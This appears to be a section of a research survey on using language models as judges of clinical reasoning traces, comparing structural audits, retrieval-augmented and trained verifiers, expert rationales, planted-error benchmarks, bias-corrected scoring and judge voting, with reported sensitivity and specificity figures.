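The audit finds more problems than Sonnet's verdicts only because the physician reads more segments. If the physician read Sonnet's 75 rejections and a random 94 of its accepted segments, they would read 169 segments, as in the audit, and about 94 of those 169 would be problematic. So for the same amount of reading, the audit does no better than Sonnet's verdicts plus a random sample. Kohli and colleagues didn't use Sonnet to label the links, so it is unknown whether a stronger model would improve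 the audit.

In mathematics, the audit lowers J from 0.494 to 0.317 for gpt-oss-120B and from 0.448 to 0.332 for gpt-oss-20B, and hardly changes it for the other two models. It rejects 37% to 52% of correct steps. A strong model can use all its information about a proof when it judges directly, but much of that information is lost when the model is restricted to labeling short links.

### Better results when the premises settle the question

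An earlier experiment in mathematics shows that checking steps against their premises can improve a judge. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first had a model list the earlier steps that each step depends on. The model then checked the step's calculation on its own and its logic against only those premises. Finally, a program searched for *accumulation errors*, which are steps that are valid in themselves but depend on a mistake. These resemble the unsupported segments in the clinical audit.

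The table shows the results for wrong solutions to primary-school word problems.

| Share of steps classified correctly | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution → premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution → premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 97% → 89% | 96% → 94% |
| Steps with their own error | 61% → 75% | 48% → 55% |
| Accumulation errors | 12% → 58% | 13% → 45% |

Here the models lose a little accuracy on correct steps and gain much more on wrong ones, which is a real improvement rather than a simple change of threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text distracts the judge and makes it more likely to accept a step. The loss was larger on harder competition problems, where Llama's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 96% to 78%. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, and a manual check found problems with 5 of 71 error labels.

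Two differences from the clinical audit could explain the better result. First, Mukherjee and colleagues' model still judges whether each step is right, and only the text it reads changes, while the model in the clinical audit just labels links. Second, the premises of a school maths step normally contain everything a judge needs to check it, but the premises of "no further imaging" don't.

The AND rule is another possible weakness, because one doubtful premise can sink everything built on it. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, replace the yes-or-no decision with probabilities in a method called ARES. ARES goes through the chain many times. On each pass, it keeps a claim as a premise with a probability equal to how strongly the claims kept so far support it. A claim's score is its average support over all passes:

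score of claim = Σ (probability of a set of premises × support from that set)

Suppose ARES keeps S4 on 90% of passes and S5 on 50%, independently. Suppose also that support for S8 is 0.7 when both are kept, 0.2 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. Both are kept on 45% of passes and only one on 50%, so S8 scores 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.50 × 0.2, or about 0.42. The original audit fails S8 because S5 failed. With ARES, a reviewer would see that S8 is doubtful and depends heavily on S5.

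The method has a mathematical guarantee that limits sampling error. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 passes are enough to put every estimated score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% probability. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes by the model that measures support, which make the exact value itself wrong.

With GPT-4o-mini measuring support, ARES scored a macro F1 of 0.90 on artificial logic puzzles with long chains of dependent errors, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary LLM judge. On PRMBench, a benchmark of mostly mathematical reasoning, both scored 0.64. With the small model Qwen3-4B, both scored about 0.50 on the long reasoning chains of DeltaBench. The experiments didn't include clinical reasoning, and ARES assumes that the starting facts are reliable.

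### Clinical links depend on unstated knowledge

A model can answer questions about a medical rule correctly and still mislabel the link between a patient's case and a statement about it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models on 40 clinical natural language inference (NLI) problems. In one, a woman with severe kidney disease is taking a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the statement says this will improve her blood sugar and protect her kidneys in the long term. The expected label is contradiction, because the dose is dangerous for her. On average, the models labelled only 25% of the problems correctly, but they were right 92% of the time when asked directly about the knowledge the problems required.

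The models did worst, at 4%, on problems like this one, where the answer depends on the combination of drug, dose, diagnosis and schedule. They tended to check these details in pairs instead of all together. Kohli and colleagues' audit is similarly limited because it allows at most two premises per link, though it can still include more facts at once if they appear together in the case.

The 25% probably understates the models' ability. If a trial reports that patients improved but has no comparison group, the benchmark labels "the treatment was effective" as a contradiction. The paper defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true, but the treatment may well have worked, so "neutral" would be a better label. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the gap between 92% and 25% is a reason to check the link labels before trusting an audit built on them.

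Another approach is to write down the missing knowledge. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each reasoning step into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model proposes a premise from the source text or from common knowledge, and the solver checks again. The researchers tested this on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles that supply their own facts and rules, and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions to be answered from research abstracts.

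| | ProofWriter | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass without added premises | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Chains that pass with added premises | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| Correct answers among chains that pass | 94% | 84% |
| Correct answers among the rest | 61% | 80% |

The last row follows from the paper's totals. Passing the check is a strong sign that the answer is right in the logic puzzles, but it hardly changes the odds of a right answer in biomedicine, where three-quarters of the chains fail even with added premises. The most common reason was that the method couldn't ground a step, much like the orphans in the urology traces. These figures concern final answers, so they don't show directly whether the check finds bad steps.

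The added premises may be more useful to a clinician than the verdict. To make "no further imaging" follow from the case, the model would have to add a premise such as "a painless varicocele needs no follow-up scan". A urologist could reject that premise immediately. Feng and colleagues say their method can't guarantee that a premise is true or that the translation into logic is accurate.

### Well supported and still wrong

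Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't check facts against the outside world. If an early premise is false, later segments that follow from it coherently can still pass. For example, if a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, the case fully supports advice to avoid amoxicillin.

The audit has a more serious problem with facts that weaken a conclusion. Suppose one segment notes that the man has a fever, another that he takes warfarin, and a third recommends ibuprofen. The fever alone supports ibuprofen, but the fever and warfarin together don't. When a second premise weakens strong support in this way, the pruning step marks the target as unstable, deletes the weaker pair and keeps the stronger single link. Because the mark is not one of the final verdicts, the recommendation could still pass on the basis of the fever, even though the trace contains the reason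 to reject it. This rule does no harm in deduction, but in clinical reasoning the deleted pair may be the most important one.

Other work also suggests that the shape of an argument reveals little about whether its individual steps are true. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning traces on science and general-knowledge questions into graphs, then trained a small network on the connections without showing it the text. The network recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of hallucinated steps and 7.0% of partly hallucinated ones. The low figures may also reflect rare classes that the network seldom guesses, but Banfi and colleagues have a good explanation, which is that redundancy depends on how a step relates to its neighbours, while a hallucination is usually a fault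 within the step. Kohli and colleagues' audit uses the text to label links, so it has information that this network lacked.

The clinical evidence is weaker. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) compared graphs of how five models diagnosed 50 difficult published cases. The average similarity between two models' graphs was 0.488 when both reached the right diagnosis and 0.484 when both were wrong. But about 89% of the similarity score comes from general graph features that hardly vary between traces, so the measure could easily miss a real difference in the reasoning.

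## Do medical evidence, expert rationales and specialist training make judges more selective?

The structural audit checks how the segments of a trace support each other, so it can't supply a fact missing from all of them, such as the need for follow-up scans in the urology case. A judge could get such facts from documents it looks up, from a physician's written reasoning, or from training on labelled errors. It becomes more selective only if it rejects more problematic segments without rejecting many more sound ones, and few experiments on these remedies measure both rates.

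### Looking up the evidence

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained Med-PRM, a process reward model (PRM) that checks each step of a reasoning trace against retrieved medical documents, such as clinical guidelines. Developers of other PRMs often label a step by having a model continue the reasoning from it many times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. That method undervalues a sound early step if the model tends to go wrong later. For Med-PRM, a language model with access to the retrieved documents labels each step, and the PRM learns from those labels.

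With this method, models with 8 billion parameters got more than 80% of final answers right on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Zheng and colleagues tested the released PRM on individual steps and found that it rejected 83.8% of the wrong ones but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones. Its Youden's J was therefore 0.24, and it erred mainly by being too strict. It may do better when given the kind of documents it was trained with.

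Med-PRM retrieves its documents once, before the check begins. If they cover testicular pain but not testicular growth, the model can't search again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called Med-TIV that can:

1. The judge reads the question and the whole trace, and writes out its analysis.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query. A search engine returns the three best matches from about 24 million passages, nearly all of them abstracts of biomedical papers and the rest from textbooks.
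3. The judge reads the passages and continues its analysis. It then searches again or gives a verdict on the whole trace, 1 if the trace has no errors and 0 if it has any.

In the paper's example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The task is to identify how the drug responsible works. The trace attributes the symptoms to a taxane, a type of cancer drug, and selects the option that describes how taxanes work. Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as a common treatment for this cancer, searches for its side effects, finds hearing damage among them and rejects the trace.

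The search confirmed the error, but the judge had already found it from memory, because it had to name cisplatin before it could look up the side effects. If a judge's reasoning never mentions testicular growth, the judge is unlikely to search for it. Even if it did, the results might not settle the question, since guidelines differ on how often a boy with a varicocele needs an ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their collection may lack regional guidelines and information on rare diseases.

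### How Med-TIV learns

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that earn more reward. The reward for each attempt is a product:

reward = correctness × format

Correctness is 1 if the verdict matches the trace's label and 0 if it doesn't. Format is 1 if the output follows the required layout, 0.25 if the verdict is right but the output has too many answer markers, and 0 otherwise.

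The judge attempts each trace several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose three of eight attempts reach the right verdict, all in the right layout. The average reward is 0.375, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.625 and each wrong one a weight of −0.375. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the weights are zero and the judge learns nothing from that trace, so the researchers filter it out.

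Half of the 20,000 traces in each round of training contain errors, so a judge that accepted everything would earn only half of the possible reward. This should discourage judges from accepting flawed traces. But the reward doesn't depend on which step the judge objected to or whether the objection was sound. Zhang and colleagues describe the training signal as an outcome reward, which suggests a trace with a vague step and the right answer would count as correct.

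### Better exam answers

To test Med-TIV, Zhang and colleagues had another model write 32 traces for each exam question. Med-TIV discarded the traces it judged to be wrong, and the most common answer among the rest became the final answer. The table shows accuracy on MedQA.

| Model writing the traces | One trace | Majority vote | Majority vote after Med-TIV's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 66.38% | 75.26% |
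| AlphaMed-7B, a medical model | 71.01% | 74.23% | 75.65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.21% | 75.26% | 75.96% |

The filter improved on a plain majority vote by 9 points for the weakest model, but by only 1.4 and 0.7 points for the two stronger ones. Med-PRM reached 69.99% on traces written by Qwen2.5-7B, with the same document collection.

Search contributed little to the improvement. In a separate comparison, whose totals differ from those in the table, a judge trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 69.60%, and one trained with search raised it to 70.54%. For AlphaMed, search added 1.02 points. These differences amount to 12 or 13 of MedQA's 1,273 questions and could be due to chance.

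Zhang and colleagues don't report how many wrong traces Med-TIV accepted, and readers can't work it out from the accuracy figures. Suppose 15 of 32 traces reach the right answer and the other 17 all reach the same wrong one. If a judge accepts 12 of the 15 and 11 of the 17, the right answer wins the vote 12 to 11, even though the judge accepted 65% of the wrong traces.

This test is an even weaker measure of how judges handle partly true steps. A trace can reach the right option through overstated or vague steps, and a filter that keeps such a trace improves the accuracy figure. The perioperative judge from the Mayo Clinic did reject 90% of incorrect responses, and it could look up evidence. But it also had explicit categories and detailed rules, so retrieval may not be the reason for its success.

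### Giving the judge a physician's reasoning

Zhou and colleagues compared judging with and without an expert rationale (a physician's written reasoning) on MedThink-Bench, their benchmark of 500 hard questions. GPT-4o-mini graded twelve models' reasoning traces twice, once against the experts' list of steps and once against its own estimate of the steps needed.

| | Experts | Judge with rationale | Judge without rationale |
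|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score for a model | 0.453 | 0.482 | 0.823 |
| Highest average score for a model | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.907 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with the experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without the rationale, the judge's ranking of the twelve models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. The judge also gave every model a high score, including 0.82 for Med42-70B, which the experts scored at 0.45. The judge's average scores were all within 8 points of each other, while the experts' spanned 31 points.

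Zhou and colleagues don't report specificity for either judge, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for the judge with the rationale. That judge correctly withheld credit for about 83% of the expert steps missing from Med42-70B's traces and about 68% of those missing from MedGemma-27B's. Its J was about 0.7 for Med42-70B and 0.6 for MedGemma-27B.

This is far better than judges usually do with omissions. DeLucia and colleagues' judges did little better than guessing when they had to infer what an answer should contain. The rationale gives the judge a list of specific things to look for, instead of asking only whether anything is missing, much as MirageCheck gives a model a specific question about an image.

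But this kind of specificity concerns missing steps. Wrong steps don't lower the score, as in the stroke patient's case, so a judge that is good at this task could still accept most partly true segments.

The comparison probably also exaggerates the benefit of the rationale. According to one passage in the paper, the experts decided for themselves which steps each question needed, but according to another, they checked whether each step on the written list appeared in the trace. If they used the list, they had the same checklist as the judge with the rationale, and some of their agreement with that judge came from sharing it.

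A rationale also doesn't help much if the judge can't apply it. Seven judges, including GPT-4o-mini and larger models, gave Llama-3.3-70B's traces average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. Three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, had the same rationales but scored the same traces between 0.70 and 0.89. Even GPT-4o-mini once gave credit for a line of reasoning that appeared in the trace but was later ruled out.

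### What a rationale costs

With rationales available, GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes on average to grade a model's traces and cost about 80 cents. These figures exclude the time and cost of writing the rationales. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. Zhou and colleagues don't report how long this took, but they say their benchmark is fairly small because expert annotation is expensive.

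Having a physician write a rationale for each case may be worthwhile for a benchmark, because one rationale can be used to grade any number of models. It rarely makes sense for a new patient, because the physician would already have done most of the work that the judge was meant to save.

Published case reports are a cheaper source of rationales because their authors often explain why they ruled out other diagnoses. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn each of 14,489 reports into a case description, a list of the authors' reasons and a final diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 100 of these cases and found the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%.

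A judge then looks for each of those reasons in a model's trace. This seems to work well, since a physician agreed with 84 of the 89 decisions they checked. The judge found 64% of the reasons in traces from DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models whose traces were available.

Wu and colleagues measure only how many of a case report's reasons a trace covers, because the report may leave out valid reasons and a judge can't assume that anything extra in the trace is wrong. The drawback is that a bad step doesn't lower the score. Models that wrote longer traces tended to cover more reasons (correlation 0.79), so a model might score higher by listing as many diagnoses as possible.

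### Training on labelled errors

Zheng and colleagues trained a judge on examples of wrong clinical steps. Their benchmark, MedPRMBench, has 6,500 test questions, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one with planted errors. These chains have 113,910 labelled steps, and another 6,870 questions are for training.

In one test example, the planted error is an invented result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. The error first appears in step 5 and recurs in steps 8 and 9, but the chain still ends with the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma.

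Language models planted the errors, and 86 physicians from top-ranked Chinese hospitals reviewed them. A second physician checked almost every review. For 1,000 of the questions, two physicians independently labelled the flawed chain. Their kappa was 0.69, compared with roughly 0.36 for the physicians in HealthBench. But both physicians saw the same proposed labels and could accept them unchanged, which probably raised their agreement.

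The table shows how often Zheng and colleagues' trained judge, a PRM built from Qwen3-8B, caught each of the 14 types of error.

| Planted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Confusing milligrams with micrograms | 97.5% |
| Dismissal of valid alternatives | Treating surgery as the only option when radiotherapy is also standard | 96.8% |
| Distraction | Building a diagnosis on an irrelevant detail | 95.5% |
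| Redundant step | Ordering an MRI for obvious appendicitis | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | Explaining hypertension by high blood pressure | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | Citing a kidney test that isn't in the case | 86.4% |
| Overconfident claim | Calling the blood salts normal when potassium is high | 86.3% |
| Too few diagnoses | Considering only a heart attack for sudden chest pain | 84.9% |
| Wrong context | Giving a child an adult dose | 81.0% |
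| Wrong timing | Treating a sudden illness as a chronic one | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | Ruling out fever, then citing a high fever | 71.3% |
| Missing safety check | Giving a drug like ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | Using outdated diagnostic criteria | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | Ordering a scan with contrast dye without checking kidney function | 53.4% |

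The three lowest figures are for errors that are hard to spot from the text alone, because something is missing or a statement looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the medical fact. "No further imaging" resembles all three. The pattern isn't perfect, since the judge caught 85% of cases where the reasoning considered too few diagnoses, which is also an omission. The 71% for contradictions is surprisingly low, because a judge could find those just by reading the chain carefully.

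Training a judge on more examples of a particular error helps it catch that error. Zheng and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one that excluded all reasoning chains with a missing safety check and one that kept most of them. The judge trained with those chains caught 20 percentage points more of the missing safety checks. The same experiment with missing prerequisites gave a gain of 7 points. In both cases, the share of error-free chains wrongly flagged rose by less than 2 points.

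The physicians' review also improved the judge, but most of what the judge learned came from the planted errors themselves. Without the review, the judge caught 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7% (averages over three training runs), and raised false alarms on 5.6% of error-free chains instead of 2.1%.

### Lenient judges and harsh ones

The trained judge has a PRMScore of 86.6%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4, the best prompted judge. PRMScore combines performance on correct and wrong steps, so the separate rates are more informative. The table uses only the chains with planted errors. J is calculated from the other two columns.

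| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 75.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 79.0% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1% | 82.5% | 0.52 |
| Med-PRM | 39.9% | 83.8% | 0.24 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 75.8% | 39.9% | 0.16 |
| Meditron3-8B | 96.4% | 9.7% | 0.06 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.9% | 85.7% | 0.02 |

Compared with GPT-5.4, the trained judge missed slightly more wrong steps but rejected far fewer correct ones. It is more selective in the way that matters for a review queue, because a clinician would waste much less time on sound reasoning. But the comparison favours the trained judge, because it had trained on errors from the same process that produced the test.

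Meditron3-8B accepts nearly everything, like the weakest judges on UroReason, and QwQ-32B rejects nearly everything, so both are almost useless here. Language models therefore don't always over-accept clinical reasoning. All eight judges that Kohli and colleagues tested were too lenient, but a different choice of models might have included a harsh one. The definition of an error may also matter, because MedPRMBench's definition explicitly includes missing reasoning, while the UroReason prompt doesn't mention it.

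General medical training doesn't seem to make a judge more selective. The five open medical models that Zheng and colleagues prompted as judges caught 35% of wrong steps on average, and the six open reasoning models caught 59%. Their average PRMScores were nearly the same (54.8% and 53.8%), so the medical models differed mainly in being more lenient. They were also smaller on average, which may explain some of the difference. But the result fits two earlier ones. OpenBioLLM was no better than Llama at finding omissions in HealthBench answers, and the specialist medical models in Jin and colleagues' image experiment accepted more of their own wrong answers than general models did. Training a model on medicine is apparently quite different from training it to detect medical errors.

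### Does the skill carry over between subjects?

Zheng and colleagues also gave the clinical chains to PRMs trained on mathematics or general reasoning. They counted a model's clinical result only if the model first came close to its published score on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, so that they wouldn't mistake a faulty set-up for a weak model. Three of six models qualified. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 94.5% of correct clinical steps but caught only 31.7% of wrong ones. The other two caught about 5% of wrong steps.

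The medical judge transferred much better to mathematics. It had never trained on labelled mathematical steps, yet it ranked fourth of ten PRMs on both ProcessBench and PRMBench. It scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.1 for the best mathematics PRM and 10.8 for Qwen3-8B before the medical training.

Zheng and colleagues judge the mathematics models by the share of errors they caught, but the medical model mainly by its rank among other PRMs. Their results therefore don't establish that checking medicine teaches a general skill while checking mathematics doesn't. On PRMBench, the medical model caught only 24.7% of wrong steps, less than the best mathematics model caught in medicine. It ranked high because the other PRMs also did poorly on PRMBench.

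Some of what Qwen3-8B learned from the medical training carried over to PRMBench. When the researchers adjusted the original Qwen3-8B to accept the same share of correct steps as the trained version, about 98%, it caught only about 8% of the wrong ones. How much carries over depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same medical training, did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on the clinical chains, with a PRMScore of 87.2%, but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Qwen3-8B probably had much of its mathematical ability before the medical training.

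### Are planted errors like real ones?

There are several reasons to doubt that the trained judge, which had a J of 0.71, would do as well on UroReason, where the best judge had a J of 0.31.

Planted errors may be recognisable from their wording. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple program that uses only the words in a single step, without the question or the rest of the chain. On a sample of correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, its PRMScore was 67.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The eleven smaller open models they prompted as judges scored at most 65.4% on the full benchmark, although the samples aren't directly comparable.

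The trained judge's verdicts also depend little on the patient described in the question. Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source and left the reasoning unchanged. Most steps about the original patient should then have become ungrounded, but 96.7% of verdicts stayed the same. Even for steps whose planted error was applying knowledge to the wrong kind of patient, 96.6% of verdicts didn't change.

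Part of this is understandable, because a chain often repeats the important facts of the case. But an invented finding is an error only because the case doesn't contain it. A judge that catches 86% of invented findings but hardly reacts when given a different case may be recognising many of them in some other way, such as by how the planted text reads. Those clues would be absent from UroReason, where a model wrote the faulty segments as part of its normal reasoning.

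The benchmark may also lack some of the hardest errors. When a physician corrected a proposed label, Zheng and colleagues kept the correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of 14,982 candidate questions because the corrections failed this vote. Questions on which physicians and models disagree are the most likely to contain a statement that a model would accept but a physician would reject.

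The trained judge caught 81% of the errors planted in reasoning from published case reports, but only 69% of those planted in model-written reasoning. All the reasoning in UroReason is model-written.

One experiment used traces without planted errors. Three models each generated 64 traces per exam question, and the trained judge's scores weighted each trace's vote on the answer. This weighting raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over an ordinary majority vote. Using only the highest-scoring trace gave lower accuracy than the majority vote in five of six comparisons. These figures measure the accuracy of answers rather than steps, but they are modest for a judge that does so well on planted errors.

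Finally, most of MedPRMBench's seven sources are collections of exam questions. Case reports supply 57% of the test questions, but the answer to each of those is a diagnosis already established in the report. Every question therefore has a known answer. The urology cases instead require a plan for what should happen next, and a reasonable plan can still lack something the patient needs.

Zheng and colleagues suggest using a physician-labelled set to test whether a judge's performance on planted errors predicts its performance on errors that models make naturally. UroReason is a small set of that kind, but Kohli and colleagues tested only prompted general-purpose models on it, not a judge trained on clinical errors.

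## What happens when a lenient judge's verdicts are put to use?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest Youden's J of the eight judges on the clinical cases, with a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.407. From those two figures, we can calculate what happens when a developer uses the judge's verdicts to score a model, or a hospital uses them to filter reasoning. The effect of using them in training is harder to predict, because the model can adapt to the judge's mistakes.

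### An inflated score

Physicians found 160 of the 305 UroReason segments sound, or 52.5%. Sonnet accepted 144 of those, but also 86 of the 145 problematic ones. A developer who had only Sonnet's verdicts would report that 75% of the model's reasoning is sound. Only 63% of the segments Sonnet accepted (144 of 230) are sound, so they aren't safe to trust. Errors like this can change decisions. When a judge replaced clinicians in choosing between German discharge summaries, it picked a different winner 42% of the time.

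A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the score. The judge accepts some sound segments and some problematic ones, so

```
reported share = true share × sensitivity
               + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)
```

Solving for the true share gives

```
true share = (reported share + specificity − 1)
             ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

For Sonnet this is (0.754 + 0.407 − 1) ÷ (0.900 + 0.407 − 1), or 0.161 ÷ 0.307, which gives 52.5% with unrounded figures. This result is necessarily correct because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same segments. The formula becomes useful with a new model. If Sonnet accepted 80% of another model's segments, the corrected estimate would be 67%.

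*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It also shows that an imperfect judge can make the score too low as well as too high. Sonnet's raw figure would be too high if fewer than about 86% of the segments were sound, and too low if more were.

The denominator in the correction is Youden's J, so the formula gives unstable estimates for a judge whose J is near zero. Qwen3-30B, for example, accepted 292 of the 305 segments. With exact counts, the formula still estimates the true share at 52.5%. But if Qwen3-30B accepted 293 segments in a new batch of the same size, the estimate would be −86%, and if it accepted 291, the estimate would be 191%. The estimates vary this much because its verdicts contain almost no information about correctness, and a correction cannot add that information.

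### How many physician labels the correction needs

The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to come from a calibration set, a sample that both physicians and the judge have labelled. A small calibration set makes the corrected score uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

```
variance = [ p(1 − p)/n
             + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m1
             + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m0 ] ÷ J²
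```

Here p is the reported share, t is the corrected share, and n is the number of new segments the judge grades. The calibration set has m1 sound segments and m0 problematic ones. Because Sonnet's J is 0.307, dividing by J² makes every margin of error more than three times as wide.

The table applies this formula to Sonnet, assuming that it grades an unlimited number of new segments, that about half of the calibration segments are sound, and that all segments are independent. The last column shows the margin if physicians labelled a random sample of the new segments without using a judge.

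| Segments labelled by physicians | 95% margin, Sonnet with correction | 95% margin, physicians only |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±40 points | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±25 points | ±10 points |
| 305 | ±15 points | ±6 points |

With Sonnet as the judge, matching the precision of physician labels alone would require about seven times as many of those labels. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can reduce the number of labels needed only if both are at least 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The Mayo Clinic's perioperative judge would also meet it and could match the precision of physician labels alone with fewer than half as many labels.

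One advantage of the correction, even for a judge like Sonnet, is that a developer can reuse an old calibration set for a new model. The new model's reasoning can be much better or worse, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But those rates may change. If the new model wrote vaguer text and Sonnet's specificity fell to 0.30, the correction would turn a true share of 52.5% into an estimate of 69%.

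*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a more stable method for small calibration sets. It estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but only allows error rates that are plausible given the physician labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The method cut mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping items by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful but far too small to make up for a J of 0.3.

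### Filtering a trace

A filter has to identify which segments are wrong, and a corrected score doesn't do that. Suppose a trace has four sound segments and four problematic ones. If the judge's mistakes on different segments are independent, the chance that it flags at least one problematic segment is 1 − (1 − specificity)⁴. The chance that it wrongly flags at least one sound segment is 1 − sensitivity⁴.

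| Judge | Flags at least one problem | Flags all four problems | Wrongly flags at least one sound segment | Flags something in a trace of eight sound segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B (0.975 / 0.103) | 35% | under 1% | 10% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.900 / 0.407) | 88% | 3% | 34% | 57% |
| Structural audit with gpt-oss-120B (0.525 / 0.641) | 98% | 17% | 92% | 99% |
| Invented balanced judge (0.80 / 0.80) | 99.8% | 41% | 59% | 83% |

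The figures in brackets are sensitivity and specificity. Sonnet does well in the first column and would be useful if a physician reread the whole trace after any flag, but the physician would also reread 57% of the faultless traces. If the physician checked only the flagged segments, they would miss more than two of the four problems on average. The structural audit is more balanced, but it flags something in nearly every trace, so it can't sort good traces from bad. Even the invented judge, which is much better than any tested on UroReason, would send back most of the faultless traces.

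The independence assumption probably makes the first column too optimistic. The judge reads the whole trace at once, so if it accepts a wrong diagnosis, it may also accept the advice that follows from it. If Sonnet's verdicts on the four problems always agreed, it would flag at least one only 41% of the time.

A lenient judge used as a filter can still improve the average quality of what it lets through. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing rare diseases in which a language model checks the leading diagnosis against evidence that a program has computed. Across 1,108 patients, about 35% of the leading diagnoses were correct. The share was 51.4% among those the model confirmed and 12.1% among those it refuted, so almost half of the confirmed diagnoses were still wrong.

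Having the same model retry rejected answers isn't a safe remedy, because the small models in Jin and colleagues' experiment eventually accepted most of their initial errors.

### Do several judges help?

A majority vote among lenient judges is more lenient than a single judge. If three independent judges each had Sonnet's error rates, the majority would accept 97% of the sound segments but reject only 36% of the problematic ones, compared with 41% for Sonnet alone. Rejecting every segment that any of the three rejected would work much better. Specificity would rise to 0.79 and sensitivity would fall to 0.73, so J would increase from Sonnet's 0.31 to 0.52.

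In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of voting on feedback about computer code. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

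Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this leniency distorts scores less than it does in urology. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would rate 94% of the feedback as valid, when the true figure is 92.5%. But it would still miss three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

Jain and colleagues' *minority veto* rejects feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges reject it. Its specificity was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and its sensitivity was 95.5%. The largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The veto still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and choosing the threshold of four required human labels.

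A regression that applies the bias-correction formula to every pair of model and judge at once gave better estimates. It finds the 14 shares of valid feedback, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities that best reproduce the 196 reported shares, while staying close to the values known from human labels. Without any human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model it did about as well as the best vote, and with labels for five it was off by 1.2 points. Comparing that error with the veto's 2.8 points slightly favours the regression, because only one labelled model was left to test it on, whereas the veto's figure was its worst result across six models. The regression estimates only the overall share of valid feedback, so it can't identify which feedback is bad.

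Voting can't catch an error that every judge misses, and all fourteen judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had independently caught 20% of the invalid feedback, all fourteen would have missed only about 4%.

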